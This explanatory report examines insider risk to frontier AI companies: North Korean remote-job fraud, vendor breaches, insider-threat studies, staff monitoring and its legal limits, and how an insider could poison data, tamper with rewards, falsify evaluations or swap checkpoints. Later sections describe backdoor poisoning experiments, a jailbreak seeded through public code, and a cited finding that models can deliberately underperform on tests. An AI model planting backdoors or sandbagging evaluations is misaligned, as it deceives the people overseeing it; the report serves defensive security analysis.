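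Investigators found that a serving US soldier with a secret clearance had also helped the scheme by hosting computers at home in California, according to The Stack's *DoJ says US soldier with "secret" clearance took money*. The employers deceived in that case included a defence contractor and a semiconductor distributor. A clearance shows that the government once investigated its holder, but an employer can't use it to verify who is doing the work.

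In July 2026 the FBI found a North Korean working remotely for the US government. *US Government Hired a North Korean IT Worker, FBI Investigating* (Alger, 2026) reports that a federal agency hired the worker, but it is unclear how. *북한인인 줄도 몰랐다"⋯美 연방정부까지 뚫은 北 IT 인력* (설, 2026) explains that direct employees go through extensive background checks, so the worker may well have come in as a contractor. In an earlier case that fits this pattern, a Maryland man received 15 months in prison for helping a North Korean in China join a software contract for the Federal Aviation Administration.

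### How close the scheme has come to AI companies

The best count of attempts comes from Okta's *North Korea's IT Workers expand beyond US big tech* (Conant and Tilley, 2025), which linked more than 130 false or borrowed identities to over 6,500 first interviews at more than 5,000 companies up to mid-2025. Half of the targets were outside the technology industry, and 27% were outside the United States. Interviews at AI companies, and at other firms adding AI to their products, had risen markedly since mid-2023.

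Conant and Tilley think the workers were probably following the job market, since AI companies were hiring more people in every kind of role. This is plausible, because the workers' superiors set them earnings targets. If they are right, AI companies can expect more applications for as long as they keep hiring remotely, whether or not the North Korean government is interested in AI. At most 10% of the candidates reached a follow-up interview, which would be about 650 out of 6,500 first interviews. Okta believes it sees only a small part of the total.

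One of the two candidates in Okta's later report, JJ, interviewed disproportionately for jobs in AI and healthcare. The other, EM, had hundreds of interviews in about a year, with a strong preference for AI roles, and got at least one job. Okta knows about the job because the employer, which it did not name, welcomed EM on LinkedIn with a photograph that was obviously AI-generated.

Impostors have got into companies that work on AI for the military. One of the jobs won in Kurrle's name was at a Californian company with a generative AI project for part of the US armed forces. The company had paid for 32 hours of onboarding when staff held a video call to confirm eligibility for employment and noticed that the person on screen was the wrong age and did not look like Kurrle. They ended the job before the impostor had done any of the military work. Prosecutors alleged that an overseas worker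 in the scheme with the 80 stolen identities opened export-controlled technical files belonging to another Californian company, a defence contractor that develops AI-powered equipment.

Neither of those companies trains frontier models, but people committing this kind of job fraud have used models from labs that do. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers were using its model Claude to invent careers, pass coding tests and then do the daily work, and that some of them could not otherwise write basic code or professional English. Two months earlier, OpenAI had reported banning accounts behind similar fraud. Some of the account users had researched how to use OBS Studio and VDO.Ninja to feed a false video signal into a call, a combination that the FBI's October 2026 advisory also lists. Neither lab reported an impostor on its own staff.

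The absence of a public case is weak evidence that no lab has hired a North Korean worker. An employer that discovers one on its payroll may have broken sanctions law, so it has good reason to deal with the matter quietly. Attendance rules do give the labs some real protection, though. A worker in north-east China can't spend three days a week in a San Francisco office, and even one week a month would require a stand-in who could pass as a machine-learning engineer among real ones.

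That protection does not extend to roles outside the attendance rules, such as xAI's remote tutors and environment specialists. Okta found many North Korean workers looking for short software contracts through third parties, and suspects that the firms supplying contractors vet them less thoroughly than the customer would vet its own staff. If an impostor is already helping to train a frontier model, they seem most likely to be a contractor supplied by a vendor.

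### Bribed contractors and breached vendors

Instead of applying for a job, a criminal can bribe someone who already has one. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had bribed some of its overseas support staff to copy customers' records. The criminals planned to pose as Coinbase and trick customers into handing over their money. They also demanded $20 million from the company to keep quiet. Coinbase refused and offered the same sum as a reward for information leading to their arrest. The breach affected 69,461 people, and the company estimated that it would cost $180 million to $400 million.

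The bribed staff needed no hacking skill, because reading customer records was their job. Reuters reported that the outsourcing firm TaskUs had caught an employee in Indore, India, photographing her work screen with her own phone. Like the North Korean screen recordings, a photograph leaves no trace in the laptop's logs. Somebody at a supervised site may notice a phone held up to a screen, as happened in Indore, but nobody is there to notice when a contractor does the same work alone at home.

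AI companies also depend on outsourced work, some of it closer to the product than customer support. Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers, programmers and other experts to write and grade the tasks that models learn from, and its customers include several leading labs. At the end of March 2026, Mercor confirmed a security breach, which it traced to LiteLLM, an open-source program that many companies use to connect their software to AI models. Attackers had inserted malicious code into LiteLLM. Wired reported that Meta paused its work with Mercor and that OpenAI was investigating whether the breach had exposed its proprietary training data.

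The attackers did this without having to deceive a lab's recruiters or bribe its engineers. The tasks they could have copied may have revealed what a lab is trying to teach its models and how it grades them. There is no public sign that the attackers changed any training tasks. But someone able to copy a vendor's tasks may also be able to edit them, and the lab would then receive the altered data through its normal deliveries.

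A few weeks later, Bloomberg reported that a small group from a private online forum had been using Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic was withholding from general release because it was so good at hacking. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group reportedly used that person's access and guessed the model's web address from how Anthropic had named earlier ones. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's systems and had no evidence of access beyond those systems. The harm was limited because, as far as is known, being able to query the model did not let the group copy its weights or change it.

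North Korean hackers, who are distinct from the job-seekers, could get in through honest employees. The FBI's *North Korean Hackers Use Secretly Recorded Webcam Library of 900+ Tech Workers* (2026) describes fake video meetings in which the hackers play a recording of someone the victim knows. They fake a technical problem and offer a "fix" that installs malicious software. They then take over the victim's accounts and use the victim's webcam footage to deceive the next target. The hackers stole more than $400 million in cryptocurrency this way in 18 months.

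They also tried to reach the people who maintain open-source software. A maintainer's account can matter more to an AI company than a junior employee's, because the company's training code may import the maintainer's package automatically. Yet the company never hired the maintainer, doesn't pay them and usually doesn't know who they are. The LiteLLM attack shows how far a malicious change to such a package can spread.

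### What the checks catch

Employers can check for fraud at each step of hiring. The cheapest check is to compare an applicant's documents with one another. *North Korean Job Fraud Expands Beyond IT Into Healthcare and Sales* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes how the security firm Huntress identified three suspected North Koreans at an Australian healthcare company, partly because two of their passports were suspiciously alike and the electronic bills they submitted as proof of address contained odd wording. All three had already started work. Document checks tend to catch careless forgers, but they don't stop people who willingly lend real documents, as Kurrle did.

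Meeting the candidate in person is a stronger check. Okta recommends that anyone hired for a position of high trust show their identity documents in person and collect their equipment at the same time. This stops an applicant who can't enter the country, and it forces a team running the fraud to find a stand-in with a matching face for every job. But the July alert describes stand-ins who turn up in person, so the company needs to establish that the same person sat the interview, collected the laptop and attends meetings. That means comparing faces after the first day too, preferably in person, given what the FBI found in the hackers' video library.

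Verified delivery, in which a courier checks the recipient's identity, is meant to counter laptop farms. It would stop a host from collecting parcels in someone else's name. Nisos noticed that its candidate wanted the laptop sent to an address that matched neither the CV nor the home of the man whose identity the candidate was using. Kurrle, however, received laptops at his own house in his own name, so a courier checking his driving licence would have found nothing wrong.

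Hardware sign-in keys protect well against stolen passwords because an attacker abroad can't copy the key. They protect much less well against a laptop farm, where the host can plug the key into the laptop and touch it when prompted. A key with a fingerprint reader would help more if the employee had to register the fingerprint at the office. The person who registered would then have to be near the laptop at every sign-in, and one host could no longer serve twenty jobs.

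The remaining technical check is for remote control itself. Companies can easily block ordinary remote-control programs, such as AnyDesk or TeamViewer, on laptops they manage, but hardware that does the same job is harder to block. In August 2026 Huntress found a PiKVM, a remote-control device, attached to the computer of an employee at a financial firm. Within days it also found a video capture card, which can pass off any video as a webcam picture. Either device might have had an innocent explanation, but the appearance of one after the other exposed the employee. The security company CrowdStrike told Otto that since May the workers have been disguising such devices, for example by making a capture card identify itself as a webcam.

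Distance is harder to disguise. Bloomberg reported in December 2025 that Amazon had caught an impostor, hired through a contractor, because keystrokes from the worker's laptop took more than 110 milliseconds to reach the company instead of a few tens of milliseconds. The delay occurred because the signal had to cross an ocean. A stand-in who lives in the United States and does the typing would not produce this delay.

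The FBI advises combining many weak signs from both human resources and security staff, because no single sign is reliable. It also warns of an unusually high risk of false alarms. For example, suppose a company has 4,000 staff, two of whom are impostors, and uses a test that catches 90% of impostors but wrongly flags 1% of honest employees. The test would flag about 40 honest people and probably both impostors. Many of those 40 would be immigrants, travellers or people who use a privacy service on their home network, and treating them as suspects may create the grievances the company hoped to avoid.

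### The candidate with nothing to hide

All these checks test whether employees are who they claim to be and where they claim to be. A planted candidate with a real name and a real doctorate, who moves to San Francisco and comes to the office every day, will pass them because the documents are genuine. The candidate conceals only whom they work for. To discover that, an employer would need something like government vetting, which investigates a person's finances, contacts and travel.

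There is no public case of a foreign state planting a researcher at a frontier AI company in this way. Despite Alfozan's alleged Saudi contacts, prosecutors have not alleged that anyone sent him to OpenAI. Planting a researcher would also be difficult. The North Korean scheme can continue after many rejections because applying again under another false name takes little effort, but a plant has to be able to do frontier research, and few people can. A state might do better to wait until a suitable person had been hired honestly, then offer them money or threaten their family. Even perfect vetting at the time of hiring would not have detected this.

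Remote hiring therefore matters a great deal for North Korean job-seekers but very little for a planted researcher. An AI company that insisted on meeting every employee and contractor in person, and on seeing them regularly afterwards, would shut out most of the job-seekers. A planted researcher would probably welcome the rule, because colleagues share more with people they spend time with in person.

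## Does remote work make insider incidents more likely or harder to spot?

Checks at hiring can't catch an honest employee who turns against the company two years later. Working from home might make that change more likely, or it might only make it harder for colleagues to notice. Researchers have spent decades studying why insiders turn against their employers, mainly in government agencies and ordinary companies. Few have compared people who work at home with people who work in an office, and no frontier AI company has published such a comparison.

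### The critical path

*Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, which Shaw and Sellers published in a CIA journal in 2015, describes a model that security teams often use to explain insiders. An employee starts with a predisposition, such as a drinking problem, trouble getting on with people, a history of breaking rules or ties to a hostile group. Then comes stress, from a bereavement, debts or a bad performance review. The employee begins to worry other people by arguing, missing work or ignoring security rules. Finally, the employer responds badly, either by doing nothing or by reacting so harshly that it makes things worse. For example, one company dismissed its chief information officer for monitoring executives' communications. Several years later he hacked the company, and he said he did it because its security staff had treated him rudely and humiliated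 him.

These factors tend to build up in roughly that order. Very few employees have all of them, and a sensible response from a manager can take someone off the path. Remote work could plausibly affect every factor after predisposition, by adding isolation to the stress, hiding the worrying behaviour or leaving managers too far away to handle it well.

Researchers built the model by studying people who had already been caught, which limits what it can predict. Shaw and Sellers cite a study in which 20 of 24 convicted American spies had difficulties with alcohol. To use that as a warning sign, an employer would need to know how many honest colleagues drank just as much. Shaw and Sellers accept that the ability to predict who will act is not well established. They are less cautious when they write that normal and well-adjusted people do not commit hostile insider acts. That claim is nearly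 impossible to test, because investigators look for flaws once they know who is guilty. Linwei Ding copied Google's files and had an offer to run a start-up's technology, and ambition is a simpler explanation that fits his case at least as well as the model does.

### Forty-nine acts of sabotage

The most detailed research on sabotage comes from the US Secret Service and CERT, a computer-security centre at Carnegie Mellon University, and was funded by the Department of Homeland Security. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Cappelli and colleagues, 2005) examined 49 incidents in American organisations between 1996 and 2002. The researchers found the cases in news databases, court records and Secret Service files, and left out any in which the insider mainly wanted money or information. They traced each case back from the damage to when the insider first had the idea, using investigators' reports,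 court papers and interviews to answer several hundred questions.

In 85% of cases the insider held a grievance before the attack, nearly always about work, and revenge was at least part of the motive in 84%. A specific event, most often the insider losing their job, triggered 92% of the attacks. In 80% of cases somebody had already noticed worrying behaviour, such as lateness, arguments or poor work, and in 31% somebody else knew something about the insider's plans or activities.

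The insiders carried out 56% of the attacks entirely by remote access, 35% entirely from the workplace and 8% from both. This isn't strong evidence against remote work, because 59% of the insiders were former employees or contractors. Someone who no longer has building access will usually attack over the network, whether they used to work in an office or at home. Remote access was also widespread, with 87% of the organisations for which the researchers had information letting employees connect remotely. The percentages describe the route that attackers took and can't be converted into the rate at which remote workers attack.

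In 26% of the cases, the insider could attack after leaving because the employer had never shut off their access. One company disabled a dismissed administrator's account but forgot his remote connection through the firewall, and he used it to take the company's system down for three days. An employer that lets people work from anywhere has more of these connections to close when someone leaves.

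Later writers have somewhat overstated dismissal as a cause of insider sabotage. Shaw and Sellers state that dismissed employees committed more than 80% of sabotage against critical infrastructure systems. In the data from Keeney and colleagues, employers had fired 48% of the former staff, or about 28% of all the insiders, so a company that monitored only people it had fired would have missed most of the insiders.

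The sample probably also leaves out the saboteurs an AI company should fear most, those who quietly poison training data. If the poisoning worked, the case would never reach a court database. Many of the attackers in the sample, by contrast, wanted their victims to know. One laid-off developer put pornographic images on his former employer's website and emailed its customers their own passwords. People discovered most of the attacks because data looked wrong or a system stopped working, and 71% came to light through customers, supervisors and others outside the security staff.

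### Traders sent home

The best comparison of home and office workers is *Work-from-home and the risk of securities misconduct* (Cumming, Firth and colleagues, 2023), which studied 162 traders at a large investment bank in London from January 2019 to March 2021. Nobody traded from home before the pandemic. In March 2020 the bank sent 86 traders home almost full time, while the other 76 kept coming in, at least on some days. The bank's software flagged suspicious trades and messages the same way throughout, so the researchers could compare how each group's record changed.

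Cumming and colleagues counted only alerts that the bank's surveillance staff still considered serious after two reviews. Alerts about the traders who moved to working from home fell from 25 before the move to 13 after it. Alerts about the other traders rose from 49 to 51, although the second period was shorter. The researchers estimate that working from home cut a trader's yearly chance of an alert by 14.7 percentage points.

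That is a large effect, but it is based on few events. One trader in the office group produced 9 of its 51 later alerts. In the researchers' preferred statistical models, the overall effect is significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard, and in a simpler model it isn't significant at all. The effect came from trading alerts, while alerts about communications changed in much the same way in both groups. Alerts also don't prove misconduct, and the software can miss it. A trader at home who passed on a tip from a personal phone would have raised no alert, so the count could have fallen partly because misconduct had moved to places the software didn't monitor. Britain's Economic and Social Research Council paid for the study. The bank supplied the data, commented on drafts and allows nobody else to check the figures.

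A much broader study points the same way. In *Fraud at a Distance?*, Barrios, Guo and Zhu (2025) found that signs of financial misreporting fell more after 2020 at companies whose work was easier to do from home, especially where jobs involved a lot of teamwork. They conclude that this kind of misconduct is often a team activity that depends on trust and meeting face to face. They measured indirect signs of misreporting across whole companies, and did not identify who was responsible or where those people worked.

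Reports from the time of the move to remote work gave the opposite impression. Jones (2020), in *Home trading triggers bank ‘black hole’ surveillance alerts*, quoted the head of Behavox, which sells monitoring software, who reported a spike in cases needing a closer look once traders were at home. He had a commercial interest in that conclusion. The markets were also in turmoil that spring, which could have produced more alerts wherever people worked, and his figures included no comparison group of office workers.

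The bank results may carry over to AI only in part. Insider trading often depends on overhearing something at the next desk, and Cumming and colleagues suggest that distance reduces both the tips and the temptation to copy colleagues who cheat. Algorithmic insights can spread in the same way, so keeping researchers apart might reduce some leaks. But one person with the right permissions can change a data filter alone, so there is little reason to expect that separating that person from colleagues would prevent sabotage.

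### The same search, at home and in the office

MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, has come closest to testing whether remote insiders are harder to spot. Its 2024 paper, *Data-Driven Cyber Indicators of Malicious Insider Threat*, compares 150 employees who worked on site in 2018 with 150 who worked remotely in 2021. Both groups had to search for and collect sensitive information on a live company network, although the on-site group did not take any of it out. Some acted as malicious insiders, and others did the same task as part of their job. MITRE received extra funding for the analysis but does not name the funder.

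The malicious searchers went about the task differently from the honest ones, and most of the warning signs that separated them worked for both remote and on-site staff. That is encouraging, but the participants were carrying out a task for researchers, so they had no real grudge and were not risking their careers. The task also resembled theft, so the experiment gives no direct evidence about sabotage, in which a person may open only the files their job requires.

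Most of the useful signs came from software on the employee's computer, not from the network. A company can therefore watch a remote employee about as well as an office employee if it manages both laptops. It will see far less of what a contractor does on their own machine, even if the contractor works in the company's office.

### Surveys, advice and large collections

Employees may be slightly less careless about security when they work from home. The Conversation's *Remote workers are more aware of cybersecurity risks than in-office employees* summarises a survey of 203 people who had recently moved to full-time remote work and 147 office workers. The remote workers said they were more aware of threats and took more precautions. The researchers suspect that office staff rely on the company to protect them. But the survey recruited participants through Amazon's online marketplace for small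 tasks and relied on what participants said about themselves, without counting mistakes.

Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks* (2026), the newest large dataset, does not settle whether remote work makes insider incidents more likely or harder to spot. It covers 7,490 incidents at 354 organisations and attributes 53% of them to negligence, 27% to malicious insiders and 20% to stolen credentials. It mainly measures costs, which averaged $19.5 million a year per organisation. The researchers included only organisations that had suffered an incident, so the data can't show how common incidents are, and the published summary does not break them down by where people worked. DTEX, which sells software for monitoring staff, paid for the study. In its announcement, *Insider Risk Costs Hit $19.5M USD Per Year*, DTEX credits "behavioral intelligence", the kind of product it sells, with saving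 $5.1 million.

CERT's collection has also grown since 2005. The Software Engineering Institute's *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats, Sixth Edition*, draws on more than 1,500 cases. More cases give a better idea of methods and motives, but they can't be used to calculate and compare incident rates because they exclude employees who did nothing wrong.

Governments mostly advise caution. Britain's National Protective Security Authority warns in *Remote and overseas working* that managers can't directly supervise remote staff and may miss problems with their security or welfare. The British government's *Guidance 1.4*, on handling official and secret material away from the office, describes the risks as different and often complex, but doesn't call them greater overall. In the United States, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added hybrid and remote work to its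 insider-threat guide in 2026, according to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026). These are informed opinions about what could go wrong, and the agencies don't offer incident rates to support them.

The worries about employees that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues collected from experts are opinions too. MITRE's *FITRE*, an undated feasibility study, drew on expert interviews, earlier behavioural research and a limited technical test, and concluded that there was "no data-driven understanding" of insider risk in remote work.

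### Why a fair comparison is hard

Companies don't choose at random who works from home. At the London bank, the traders who went home had fewer alerts than their colleagues even while everyone was still in the office. In a call-centre study by Emanuel, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, and a co-author, remote staff were about 12% less productive than office staff, but only a third of that gap came from working remotely. The rest arose because less productive workers had taken the remote jobs. A simple comparison would have made home working look better than it was at the bank and worse than it was at the call centre. An AI company might let its most trusted researchers live elsewhere, or it might use remote contractors it barely knows, and either choice would bias a comparison of its remote and office staff.

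The incidents are also rare. Suppose one office employee in 1,000 commits a serious act each year, and working from home doubles that risk. By a standard calculation, a study would have to follow about 23,500 people in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Any one company has far fewer people than that training models.

Even a large study would count only the offences that someone discovered. If office staff commit 10 offences and the company catches 60%, it records 6. If the same number of remote staff commit 15 and the company catches 40%, it also records 6. The company would conclude that location made no difference, even though remote work had made offences both more common and harder to spot.

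### What colleagues notice, and what computers record

People who work apart have fewer chances to notice a colleague's distress. Lateness, drinking and quarrels in the corridor are hard to see on a video call, though bad work and hostile messages remain visible. A contributor to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, argues that changes in behaviour are far harder to observe in remote staff. The 2005 sabotage cases give that some support, since people at work had noticed the insider's behaviour in nearly all the cases where it had worried someone.

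But noticing warning signs only helps if someone acts on them. City Security Magazine's *Insider Threat* quotes an earlier British government study of insiders, which found that poor management oversight meant many of the warning signs "were noticed but went unaddressed". Remote work makes signs harder to notice, but many employers were already failing to act on the ones they saw. A remote manager who speaks to each person every week and follows up on what they hear may do better than an indifferent manager in the same office.

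Distance could also weaken loyalty. *Mitigating Gig and Remote Worker Misconduct* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) argues that people who rarely see their employer feel less connected to it and so behave worse. An experiment supports the link between distance and isolation. Choudhury, Khanna and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned how many days each employee of an organisation in Bangladesh spent in the office over nine weeks. Staff with an intermediate number of office days reported less isolation from colleagues. The experiment did not measure theft or sabotage, and feeling left out is very different from attacking an employer. Still, grievances were so common among the saboteurs in the 2005 study that a company should care whether its remote staff feel ignored.

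Working unsupervised at home mainly increases the risk of leaks, because nobody is there to see an employee photograph a screen. It helps a saboteur much less, because to someone across an office, a malicious edit to a scoring program looks like ordinary typing. A colleague would have to read and understand the change to catch it, which they can do equally well from home.

On the other hand, remote work leaves more of a record, because people send messages where they might have had an unlogged conversation at a desk. In the Bangladesh experiment, hybrid work increased the number of emails, the number of people who received them and the amount of distinct information they contained. That gives investigators more to search but also creates more copies of anything secret. System logs helped identify the insider in 70% of the cases that Keeney and colleagues studied twenty years ago, and remote-access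 logs were the most common type. But the logs mostly helped after the damage was done. To stop an insider earlier, someone has to pick out the worrying entries among millions of harmless ones.

### How behaviour monitoring works

Companies try to spot insider incidents with behaviour monitoring software, known as user and entity behaviour analytics (UEBA). The software records each account's sign-ins, commands, file openings and data transfers. Over several weeks it establishes what is normal for each person, and often for others in the same job, then scores departures from that pattern. A researcher who opens 30 files on most days but 3,000 one night gets a high score, and a new location or an unfamiliar laptop raises it further. If the score passes a set threshold, the software alerts an analyst, who decides whether to investigate.

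Software that flags unusual behaviour can detect malicious acts only if they are unusual for that person. A new employee has no history to compare with, and a thief can copy a little every week until the copying looks normal. In MITRE's experiments, employees used 76 techniques to avoid suspicion, and many of the techniques for evading notice or removing data broke no rule. Sabotage is even harder for the software to detect, because many of the staff change training code as part of their daily work.

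More detailed analysis doesn't necessarily help detect insiders. MITRE tested almost six million sequences of suspicious actions to see whether their order helped identify insiders, and only 13 looked useful. It recommends watching for risky actions that occur together, and for the searching and collecting that come before a theft, instead of relying on catching the data as it leaves.

False alarms are as much of a problem here as in the search for impostors. Suppose a company has 2,000 staff, two of them malicious, and each month its tool flags 80% of the malicious staff and 1% of the honest ones. On average it would flag 1.6 malicious employees and 20 honest ones, so only about 7% of those flagged would be malicious.

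Suppose the staff work from several countries, travel often and restart failed training runs at midnight. Their normal patterns vary so much that the tool flags twice as many honest employees, or 40 a month. It still catches 1.6 malicious employees a month, so only about 4% of the flags are right. In the two lower rows of the table, the company watches only the 200 people who can change training data or code, and both malicious employees are among them.

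| Staff watched | Working pattern | Malicious staff flagged per month | Honest staff flagged per month | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 | Regular | 1.6 | 20 | 7% |
| All 2,000 | Irregular hours and places | 1.6 | 40 | 4% |
| 200 with pipeline access | Regular | 1.6 | 2 | 45% |
| 200 with pipeline access | Irregular hours and places | 1.6 | 4 | 29% |

Narrowing the group improves the odds far more than regular office hours do, but only if the malicious employees are in that group. If the company forgets to include a malicious cluster administrator, the tool will never flag that person.

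A share of 4% is also manageable. If an analyst can clear a typical flag in four hours, 42 flags take 168 hours, or about a month of one person's work. The greater danger is that an analyst who has cleared 25 innocent people in a row will expect the next one to be innocent too. Google's security staff noticed Ding's last uploads, questioned him and closed the case.

One easy improvement is to stop treating late work as suspicious. MITRE advises against using working hours as a warning sign unless they are extreme, although 58% of the attacks in the 2005 study took place outside normal working hours. When engineers look after a training run in shifts, a command at 3 a.m. is almost no evidence of bad intent.

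### When watching people makes them worse

Heavy monitoring can create resentment. For *Stripped of Agency*, a paper in the *Journal of Management*, Thiel and colleagues gave about 200 American employees a set of tasks and told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance. That half cheated more. The researchers think this is because surveillance makes people feel less responsible for their conduct. The effect was weaker among people who thought their employer treated them fairly.

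Other evidence suggests that monitoring can reduce misconduct. Pierce, Snow and McAfee, in *Cleaning House* (2015), followed 392 American restaurants as they adopted software designed to detect theft by waiters, and found that theft fell by about a fifth. The restaurants adopted the software at different times and were not randomly assigned to it, but the study involved real money and real jobs. The software also targeted a particular offence, whereas Thiel's participants had their work monitored in general. Neither study involved sabotage or highly paid researchers with other job offers. Together they suggest that an AI company should record who changes the training pipeline and explain to staff why it does so, but should not count keystrokes or take webcam pictures, which would annoy many people and reveal little about a harmful edit.

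### The law at the kitchen table

The law also limits this monitoring, and the limits depend on where the employee lives. Under the data-protection rules of the European Union and the United Kingdom, an employer needs a lawful reason to monitor staff, must usually tell them about it and must collect no more data than the purpose requires. If the monitoring is likely to be highly intrusive, the employer must assess the risks to staff in advance. Consent is rarely a sufficient reason, because an employee can't easily refuse. The *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk*, from CERT at the Software Engineering Institute, matches the EU's data-protection principles to the parts of an insider-risk programme.

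Working at home strengthens an employee's case against being monitored. Britain's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, advised employers in 2023 that workers are likely to expect more privacy at home than in the workplace. In 2022 a Dutch court ruled against Chetu, an American software company that had dismissed a remote employee in the Netherlands for refusing to leave his webcam on all day. The court ordered Chetu to pay him roughly €75,000, including compensation and unpaid wages.

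American employers have more freedom to monitor staff, especially on company-owned computers. Federal law restricts intercepting private communications but makes exceptions for consent and for some business purposes. New York requires private employers to give new staff written notice if they monitor email, internet use or phone calls. An AI company with staff in San Francisco, London and Zurich may therefore be able to collect much more data about some employees than others.

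Logging commands on the company's servers causes the fewest problems, because the log contains little besides work. A microphone or camera in a home also records people who don't work for the company. California generally requires everyone in a confidential conversation to agree before anyone records it, and an employee who signs a monitoring policy doesn't consent for a spouse or flatmate.

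## What could a person with access to training change?

Logging commands on a company's servers helps only if somebody can tell a harmful command from an ordinary one. How soon anyone notices tampering with training depends on what the person changes.

*AI Integrity*, published by the think tank IAPS, separates damage that makes a model worse from hidden behaviour that makes it work for the attacker. An insider could introduce either at several points in the training pipeline. None of the harms in the table requires physical presence, which matters only for damage to the machines themselves. Data-centre technicians can reach those machines, but most researchers can't. The table's last column is a rough judgement.

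| Step | What an insider could do | Access needed | How visible the result is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection and filtering | Poison the data so that the model learns hidden behaviour | Permission to add documents or change filters; for public web data, none | Very low until the trigger appears |
| Pretraining | Waste computing time by stopping or slowing the run | Permission to change or submit jobs on the cluster | High for a crash, low for a slight slowdown |
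| Pretraining | Quietly reduce the model's quality | Permission to change training code, settings or the data mix | Medium, because honest mistakes look the same |
| Later training | Add poisoned examples | Ability to submit examples, which many contractors have | Low |
| Later training | Alter the reward so that bad answers score well | Permission to change scoring code or reward models, or a job rating answers | High for a broad change, low for a narrow one |
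| Evaluation | Falsify results so that a bad model passes | Permission to change tests, scoring scripts or stored results | Low unless someone else repeats the tests |
| Storage and release | Swap the approved checkpoint for another | Permission to write to storage or choose which file goes into service | Low unless someone compares checksums |

### Wasted time and lost quality

A crashed training run is easy to notice but hard to blame on anyone, as the ByteDance case suggests. A slowdown is harder to notice. If somebody made the software 5% slower during a $200 million run, roughly the cost RAND cites for Gemini Ultra, the company would lose about $10 million and get its model a few days late. Its engineers would probably blame a badly tuned network. IAPS leaves this kind of attack out of its analysis but considers it quite plausible if the United States and China enter an AI arms race.

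IAPS considers lower quality relatively easy to detect because it should show in benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions that developers use to compare models. That is true of large losses. Small ones are harder to detect because developers can only estimate what a new model should score, based on smaller models, and the estimate has a margin of error. A company that expected 80% on a test and got 78% would look for a bug or a bad batch of data, and might well find one that had nothing to do with the insider.

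Crude changes to a model's weights are a poor choice for a saboteur. According to IAPS, adding random noise to the weights makes the model's errors jump, which stands out against the measurements developers routinely save with each checkpoint.

It is also unclear who would want to do this. IAPS thinks states are unlikely to degrade models until AI becomes central to weapons, and that criminals would make more money from stealing weights or from ransomware. An employee with a grudge, like most of the saboteurs in the 2005 study, would not need a strategic or financial reason.

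### Rewards, tests and checkpoints

Reinforcement learning gives an insider a more precise way to change a model's behaviour. If code with a certain flaw earns full marks, the model will learn to include that flaw. Engineers watching the run would see the average reward climb as usual, because the model is getting better at earning it.

An honest mistake at OpenAI shows how a bad reward can get past testing. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users excessively. OpenAI blamed this partly on a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The results of its usual tests had looked fine. Users complained within days, and the company withdrew the update. Users noticed the flattery because it appeared in every sort of conversation. A reward that favoured one flaw in one kind of code would affect far fewer people,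 and most of them would take the flaw for an ordinary bug.

A person who can edit the scoring script or the results file could falsify a model's evaluation without changing the model or needing access to its weights. They could make a dangerous model look safe, or make a good one look bad so that the company delays it. A separate team that repeated the tests with its own copy of the script would probably expose the fraud.

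Repeating the tests would not help if the insider had tampered with the model instead, because every honest tester would get the same false result. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) cites Van der Weij and colleagues as showing that a language model can deliberately do badly on chosen tests while staying capable in general.

IAPS is more worried about swapped checkpoints, where an attacker trains a separate, poisoned model and replaces the approved one with it. The earlier reviews then apply to a model that nobody is using. The insider needs processors to train the substitute and permission to install it. But the insider can do the training on the company's own cluster, so limits on outgoing data don't prevent the swap.

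### Two hundred and fifty documents

Poisoning pretraining data can take the least access of all, and researchers have studied it closely. In October 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute published what was then the largest experiment on it, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the training data. They wanted to plant a simple backdoor, with which the model would produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared but otherwise behave normally.

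The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The 13-billion-weight models trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned share was 0.00016%, or about one token in 620,000. For the smallest models the share was 0.0035%, about 22 times higher, but the effect was much the same.

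Earlier studies assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. If the number of documents matters instead, large models are easier to poison, because their training data contains more clean text to hide the documents in. In a run of 15 trillion tokens, 250 poisoned documents would make up about one token in 36 million, too few to find by reading random samples. Whether 250 would still be enough in a run that size is unknown.

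Gibberish is also one of the easiest things to teach a model, and an attacker could do little with it except cause a nuisance. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the later training that a real product goes through. In a smaller experiment, they trained a model to switch from English to German in response to a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened this behavior.

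They found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, a later stage of training that uses example answers. The backdoor made a model comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean ones from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

This second result probably matters more for a distributed workforce. Souly and colleagues point out that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an attacker might infiltrate, but add that few people have studied how practical this is. IAPS suspects that companies vet contractors' data less strictly than web pages, because they know that strangers try to poison the web but may underestimate the risk from people they pay.

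Outsiders have already poisoned a model's training data. According to IAPS, a security researcher who calls himself Pliny the Liberator placed text in public code repositories, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on it, and users could then bypass the model's safeguards. IAPS calls this sort of attack "spray and pray" because the attacker can't control whether the text gets past the filters. An insider can read the filters and may be able to check what got through. Anyone with a website can try to poison pretraining data, so a job at the company mostly makes an attacker more certain of getting text past the filters.

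### Does later training wash a backdoor out?

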